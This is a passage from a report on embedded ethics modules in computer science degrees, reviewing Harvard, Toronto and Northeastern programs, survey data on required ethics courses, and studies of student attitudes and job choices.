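- Transdisciplinary: the disciplines work together within a shared framework that combines their concepts and methods.

Goetze, who then taught in Harvard's program, applies the middle category to Ellie Lasater-Guttmann's 2021 module for a course on economics and computation. The course covers mechanism design, the study of rules for making collective decisions. The module was about how Boston assigned children to public schools.

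Boston's original system filled places by first choices before it considered second choices. Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Ana and Ben both like A best and B second, while Cal likes B best. Ben has priority at A, and Ana has priority over Cal at B. If all three families answer honestly, Ben gets A and Cal gets B. Ana ends up at C, because B is full before the system reaches her second choice. If her parents pretend B is their first choice, she gets a place there.

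Families who understand the rules can therefore gain at the expense of those who don't. In a strategy-proof system, no family can do better by misreporting its preferences. One such system, deferred acceptance, keeps every place provisional until the end, so Ana can apply to A, lose to Ben, and still take the place at B from Cal.

In the module, students played parents ranking schools and compared the results of the original system with those of a strategy-proof one. They then considered how each system would affect different demographic groups. Students can use mechanism design to explain how a family can manipulate the system, and philosophy to explain why that might violate equality of opportunity. Goetze adds that the case raises the question of why some schools are so much worse than others, which resembles Ferdman and Ratti's "what needs to change?"

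In a multidisciplinary version, this course would teach the mechanism and a separate ethics course would cover fairness. In a transdisciplinary version, students would learn to regard a system that disadvantages uninformed families as badly engineered, just as if it gave wrong results. School choice is an easy case for this because strategy-proofness, a mathematical property, also removes one kind of unfairness, and few technical criteria match an ethical one so closely.

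Goetze also counts reflection questions as multidisciplinary if students get no ethics instruction with them. Some of Brown's early homework probably fits that description, even though it was part of a technical course. Stanford's warehouse assignment is interdisciplinary because students need both ethics and computer science to complete it.

Goetze argues that programs should be at least interdisciplinary, partly because, as the founders of Harvard's program argued, teaching ethics separately makes it look like an afterthought. Goetze reasons from the goals of ethics teaching and does not compare what students learn under each approach. The transdisciplinary ideal is expensive, and it may encourage engineers to believe they can solve social problems alone. To address that worry, Goetze proposes training specialists in computing ethics who work in teams with other engineers, all of whom know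 some ethics.

### How far the approach has spread

Harvard's program has helped start others at Stanford, the University of Toronto, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, according to the Harvard Gazette. With money from the National Science Foundation, it also helped nine members of the Computing Alliance of Hispanic-Serving Institutions pilot ethics programs focused on AI. The nine include New Mexico State University and two campuses of California State University.

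Kopec said that Harvard can train teams from other universities in a week, and that they can add modules without waiting for new faculty or course approvals. This matters for colleges that don't have a philosopher available. But a week is short compared with the years of training behind a Harvard module, and Brown's first year shows what can go wrong when nobody on a course feels confident in the subject.

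Stanford has put its modules on a public website, where other universities can borrow them, and in March 2023 it held a conference for people running or planning similar programs. Speakers advised starting with a few willing professors and relying on student demand to expand the program, as Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023) reports. That is a practical way to begin, but a program that depends on professors volunteering can't guarantee that every student gets any ethics teaching.

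*‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 computer science programs in 33 countries and found that 33% required a stand-alone course on computing ethics. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) found that 55% of a random sample of 100 US programs required some ethics instruction.

The figures differ partly because Weichert and colleagues left out ethics taught inside technical courses, while Barkhuff and Zegura counted both that and separate ethics courses. Under Weichert and colleagues' method, a university that put a module in every required course but had no separate ethics course would count as offering no ethics teaching.

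The samples differ as well. Weichert and colleagues chose universities from a world ranking and added the remaining US universities with the highest level of research activity. Barkhuff and Zegura randomly sampled 100 programs from all four-year public and nonprofit programs in the United States, including those at small colleges. So subtracting 33 from 55 doesn't give the share of programs that rely on embedded teaching. The 145 US programs in Weichert and colleagues' survey are a somewhat closer comparison, and about 40% of them required a stand-alone course. But Barkhuff and Zegura's sample still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

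Stand-alone requirements were less common at the most prestigious US universities. Of the 26 that ranked in the world's top 100 for computer science, 14 offered no computing ethics course, compared with 5 of the 17 that ranked between 100 and 200. Weichert and colleagues found this worrying. Some of those 14 may teach ethics through modules instead, but the survey excluded modules, so it can't show how many.

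## What studies at Toronto and Northeastern measured

Researchers at the University of Toronto and Northeastern University surveyed students before and after a single module, asking about their attitudes and confidence. In *Embedded EthiCS*, the founders of Harvard's program had dismissed such surveys as not useful. The Harvard pilot survey had mostly asked whether students liked the sessions.

### Two modules on contact tracing

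The University of Toronto started its Embedded Ethics Education Initiative in 2020. Computer scientists and philosophers design and teach the modules together. The initiative now has more than 10,000 enrollments a year, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, though a student who takes several of the courses presumably counts more than once.

Diane Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues ran the program's first study in winter 2021. They put two modules into a second programming course for computer science majors, in weeks 8 and 12. The topic was contact tracing for COVID-19, which can protect public health but reduce privacy. Students argued for the position of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional or someone who cares about privacy above all. The researchers wanted students to feel safe in the discussion, and the assigned roles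 let them take part without revealing their own opinions. A short writing task counted for 1% of the course grade.

The control group took a different second programming course, which had no modules. Both groups answered the same six questions at the start and end of the study. The questions covered their interest in ethical issues in technology and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could deal with such issues. The answers add up to a score of at most 42. *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the 2022 paper, gives these results:

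| | With modules | Without modules |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 217 | 624 |
| Average score at the start | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| Average score at the end | 32.39 | 28.21 |
| Change | +4.25 | +0.34 |

The net gain is 3.9 points, or about two-thirds of a point per question. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores vary, was between 6 and 7 points in each group at the start, so the gain is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with modules would finish ahead of roughly 72% of similar students without them. That is a sizable change for two modules, and it shows that a survey can detect a short-term effect. It doesn't measure the long-term effect that mattered most to the founders of Harvard's program.

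The researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Women made up 24% of the module group and 38% of the control group, and the control group had more students who were the first in their families to go to college. The two groups had nearly equal starting scores, so it is unlikely that the module group was keener from the outset. But something else in the majors' course could have raised scores during the term, such as a lecturer who often talked about the social effects of technology. If the researchers had randomly chosen which students within one course got the modules, an influence like that would have affected both groups alike.

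The topic and timing also favored the modules. Students were living through the pandemic, and the founders of Harvard's program had found that modules work best on issues students already care about. The second module came in week 12, so students probably took the final survey soon afterward, while the material was fresh.

### After the first module

The next Toronto study, published in 2023, looked at students who had modules in more than one course. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, summarize three of its findings:

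- The gain from a first module was reproducible.
- Having several modules in one semester did not raise students' scores further.
- Scores fell between semesters, but modules in a later semester could bring them back up to the original level.

These results are not what the habituation hypothesis predicts. If modules have a compounding effect, scores should keep climbing as students take more of them, and a habit should last through a few months without teaching. The scale's upper limit probably doesn't explain why scores leveled off, because the module group in the first study still finished almost 10 points below the maximum.

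However, the scale measures interest and confidence, not habits. A student could start routinely checking designs for privacy problems without feeling more confident about ethics. The findings count against the idea that confidence builds from one module to the next, but they don't show whether habits build that way.

They also give a different reason to spread modules over a degree, which is to renew an effect that fades. In the abstract on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, Horton and colleagues conclude that a modest number of modules at intervals may be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence. Toronto's plan fits this conclusion. According to the university, by 2025 a typical computer science student was to have at least one module in each of the four years. It would help a program as short of staff as Harvard's if one module a semester worked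 as well as three.

### Reports from work placements

In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied students who had gone on to placements in industry or research. They examined whether the modules had led students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether students had become better at recognizing ethical issues at work, and whether they thought the modules had helped them handle those issues. They concluded that modules can have these effects, but the question needs further study. Horton said in the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* that modules in only one or two courses were enough to inspire students to learn more.

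Of the Toronto studies, this study comes closest to the test of work in industry that Simmons proposed for Harvard's program. But its evidence is self-reported, and a student who reports noticing many ethical problems may have had a placement that involved more of them. The question about whether the modules helped can't have a control group, because only students who took a module can answer it.

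The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes a few students on their internships. One added accessibility features that the job didn't require, at the student's own expense. Students in a Harvard pilot module had debated almost the same choice as a hypothetical case. Another intern, a data engineer, realized that some personal data might have been collected unethically and handled it more carefully. These are examples of conduct, which an attitude scale can't measure. But the program picked them for its own website, so they are little evidence of how often a module changes what someone does at work.

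### Northeastern's modules

Northeastern's program began in 2019 with support from the Mozilla Foundation. By fall 2021, two permanent teachers, Meica Magnani and Vance Ricks, were running the modules. Both had joint posts in philosophy and computer science. The modules took up about as much of their teaching as one course.

The modules teach a procedure called values analysis. Students list the people a technology affects, directly or indirectly, and work out what each of them has at stake. They then look for places where those interests conflict, and for technical or policy changes that might reduce the conflicts.

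In the artificial intelligence course, Magnani started with the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. Students worked through some of these choices, then discussed whether a survey of public intuitions is a good guide to how the cars should operate. A second session covered bias in automated decisions. For homework, students analyzed an application such as autonomous weapons or care robots, including the worst that could happen if it became widely used.

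Ricks's module, for a course on data mining and machine learning, contrasted fair treatment with fair outcomes. Students played an online game in which they designed a hiring procedure, and the class checked whether any group had satisfied both ideas of fairness.

### Four attitudes, before and after

In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues tested whether the modules changed four attitudes. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before they collected any data. This makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

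Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, before and after the module. The researchers hoped for less agreement with the statement about the law and more agreement with the other three. The last column of the table gives the share of students who chose the most desirable answer before the module.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Already at the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
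| Technology design involves values at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 25% |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | 64% |
| Every design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | 50% |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 61% |
| Check question: before enrolling, I was confident that I only wanted to major in computer science or a related field | 3.63 | 3.71 | – |

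Taken alone, every change except the one about experts was statistically significant. The check question weakens that result. It asks how students felt before they came to Northeastern, which no module can change, yet the average answer rose by 0.08. Random variation, or a tendency to choose higher answers the second time, can evidently move an average by that much, and the gains on moral implications and on experts were no larger.

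When Kopec and colleagues compared each change with the change on the check question, only the statements about values in design and about the law still showed a clear effect. Agreement with the statement about the law fell, so a general drift toward higher answers can't explain that result.

High starting scores limited how much the modules could raise them. On moral implications, 64% of students already strongly agreed, so their answers couldn't go any higher. One rough way to allow for this is to divide each change in the average score by the largest improvement possible. The result is 30% for the statement about values in design, 14% to 23% for the other three statements, and 6% for the check question. This makes the modules look somewhat better, but the smallest changes may still be noise.

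Kopec and colleagues suggest that a seven-point scale might have shown more of an effect. The modules may also have had little to change, which would fit Bashkansky's complaint about the Harvard modules.

Unlike the 2022 Toronto study, this one had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the modules from everything else that happened during the semester. The courses enrolled 416 students, but only 189 pairs of responses remained after the researchers excluded students who rushed through a survey, attended no session, or didn't submit exactly one survey before and one after. The researchers had set these rules in advance. The remaining students were probably more conscientious than the rest.

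Students were more positive when the final survey asked them directly about the module's effects. The average was 4.13 for noticing ethical implications better, 4.23 for appreciating the range of ethical concerns, 4.03 for motivation to address them, and 3.88 for knowing how to find help. As a check on whether students were just giving the answers the researchers wanted, the survey also asked if the module had improved their programming. The average was 2.58, below the midpoint, so students were not agreeing with everything. This doesn't rule out answers meant to be kind to the teacher, because students would know that an ethics module isn't supposed to improve their programming.

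### Northeastern's challenge to Harvard's advice

Kopec and colleagues used their results to question two parts of the advice in the 2019 Harvard article. The founders had written that computer science professors' full participation in designing a module and personal involvement in the class session were crucial. At Northeastern, because of the pandemic and scheduling problems, the teachers prepared some modules with minimal input from the professors, and not every professor took an active part in class. The founders had also written that a program needs money for teaching assistants and postdoctoral fellows. Northeastern has no doctoral program in philosophy, and its permanent teachers ran all the modules in the study.

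The results show that a program can produce modest gains under these conditions. The study did not compare modules that involved professors with modules that didn't, so it doesn't rule out that their involvement makes a difference. Some of the modules were also revisions of earlier ones that professors had helped create. Kopec and colleagues thought more involvement would help, and Kopec, the lead author, said much the same after he became director of Harvard's program.

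The challenge on staffing is stronger. Two teachers covered seven sections of five courses as a small part of their jobs, although postdoctoral researchers had been on the team at various times since 2019. A university without a philosophy doctoral program could copy this arrangement if it is willing to create permanent posts that span the philosophy and computer science departments.

### Modules compared with whole courses

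Neither university compared modules with a stand-alone course. The best-known evidence on this comes from other fields. Antes and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for scientists in a meta-analysis. May and Luth (2012) report in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Education* that stand-alone courses were more effective overall than embedded ones, and that the more rigorous studies tended to find smaller effects. Most of the teaching was in medicine, health and psychology, so the result may not apply to computer science.

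May and Luth expected to find the same advantage among engineering and science students at three universities in the American Midwest. Their study was part of a project in which professors attended a five-day workshop on ethics and how to teach it. May and Luth compared students in courses with no ethics, courses with embedded ethics, and stand-alone ethics courses. They tested the students at the start and end of a semester. The table shows average scores at the end, adjusted for starting scores and for differences such as gender and level of education.

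| Measure | No ethics | Embedded | Stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking other people's perspectives (self-rated, 1–7) | 4.96 | 5.34 | 5.30 |
| Confidence in handling ethical problems at work (self-rated, 1–5) | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Moral courage (self-rated, 1–7) | 5.13 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Moral judgment (test score) | 42.51 | 42.94 | 40.84 |
| Knowledge of research ethics (30 questions) | 15.55 | 14.47 | 16.36 |

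On the three self-rated measures, both kinds of teaching did better than none, and stand-alone courses had no advantage over embedded ones. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Each group had only about 20 to 40 students on most measures, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The stand-alone courses were also short, usually worth one or two credit hours, and some were online, so a full course might have done better.

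The bottom two rows matter more for the Toronto and Northeastern studies. The moral judgment test presents five stories about social problems and asks students which considerations are important in deciding what to do. Students score higher if they favor principles such as due process and basic rights over personal advantage. Students rated themselves as more capable after the ethics teaching, but neither kind of teaching improved their scores on this test or on the knowledge test.

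The tests may not have matched the teaching well. May and Luth point out that the knowledge test leaned toward biomedical research and that the professors tended to teach practical decision-making instead of moral theory. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on self-efficacy. Students who feel able to raise a problem with a manager may be more likely to do it, but they can also gain that confidence without getting better at spotting the problem.

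### Choosing an employer

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents listed the companies they had applied to, ranked what mattered to them in a job, and rated their concern about five issues: military uses of their work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy, and harm to mental health. If a respondent was concerned about an issue and had applied to a company with a record on it, the researchers described examples of the company's conduct and asked the respondent to explain.

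Ethical concerns ranked last among the six listed considerations, with an average rank of 5.01, while pay ranked first, at 2.31. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who were concerned about an issue and had applied to a company connected with it, 55% said the examples made them less likely to apply there. So ethical beliefs had some influence, at least on what respondents said they would do, but many were willing to set them aside.

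Some respondents said that the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns, or that every large company does something objectionable. Others needed the work. One said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Lattman's deeper objection to the Harvard modules was that people can see an ethical problem and still go ahead, and these answers show how that happens.

The researchers checked the degree requirements of some respondents, almost all of whom attended universities that required some ethics teaching, either as a separate course or in modules. The survey doesn't show that this teaching failed, because it had no comparison group of students without it, who might have cared even less. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Applying to Amazon is not in itself unethical, so the survey measures only whether people acted on their stated concerns.

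Respondents also underestimated how much other people in computer science cared. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the prevailing view in the field. Class discussions could correct that impression, since students would hear what their classmates think. But the existing courses may give them little chance to discuss their own careers. Abdalla and colleagues looked at ethics syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities.
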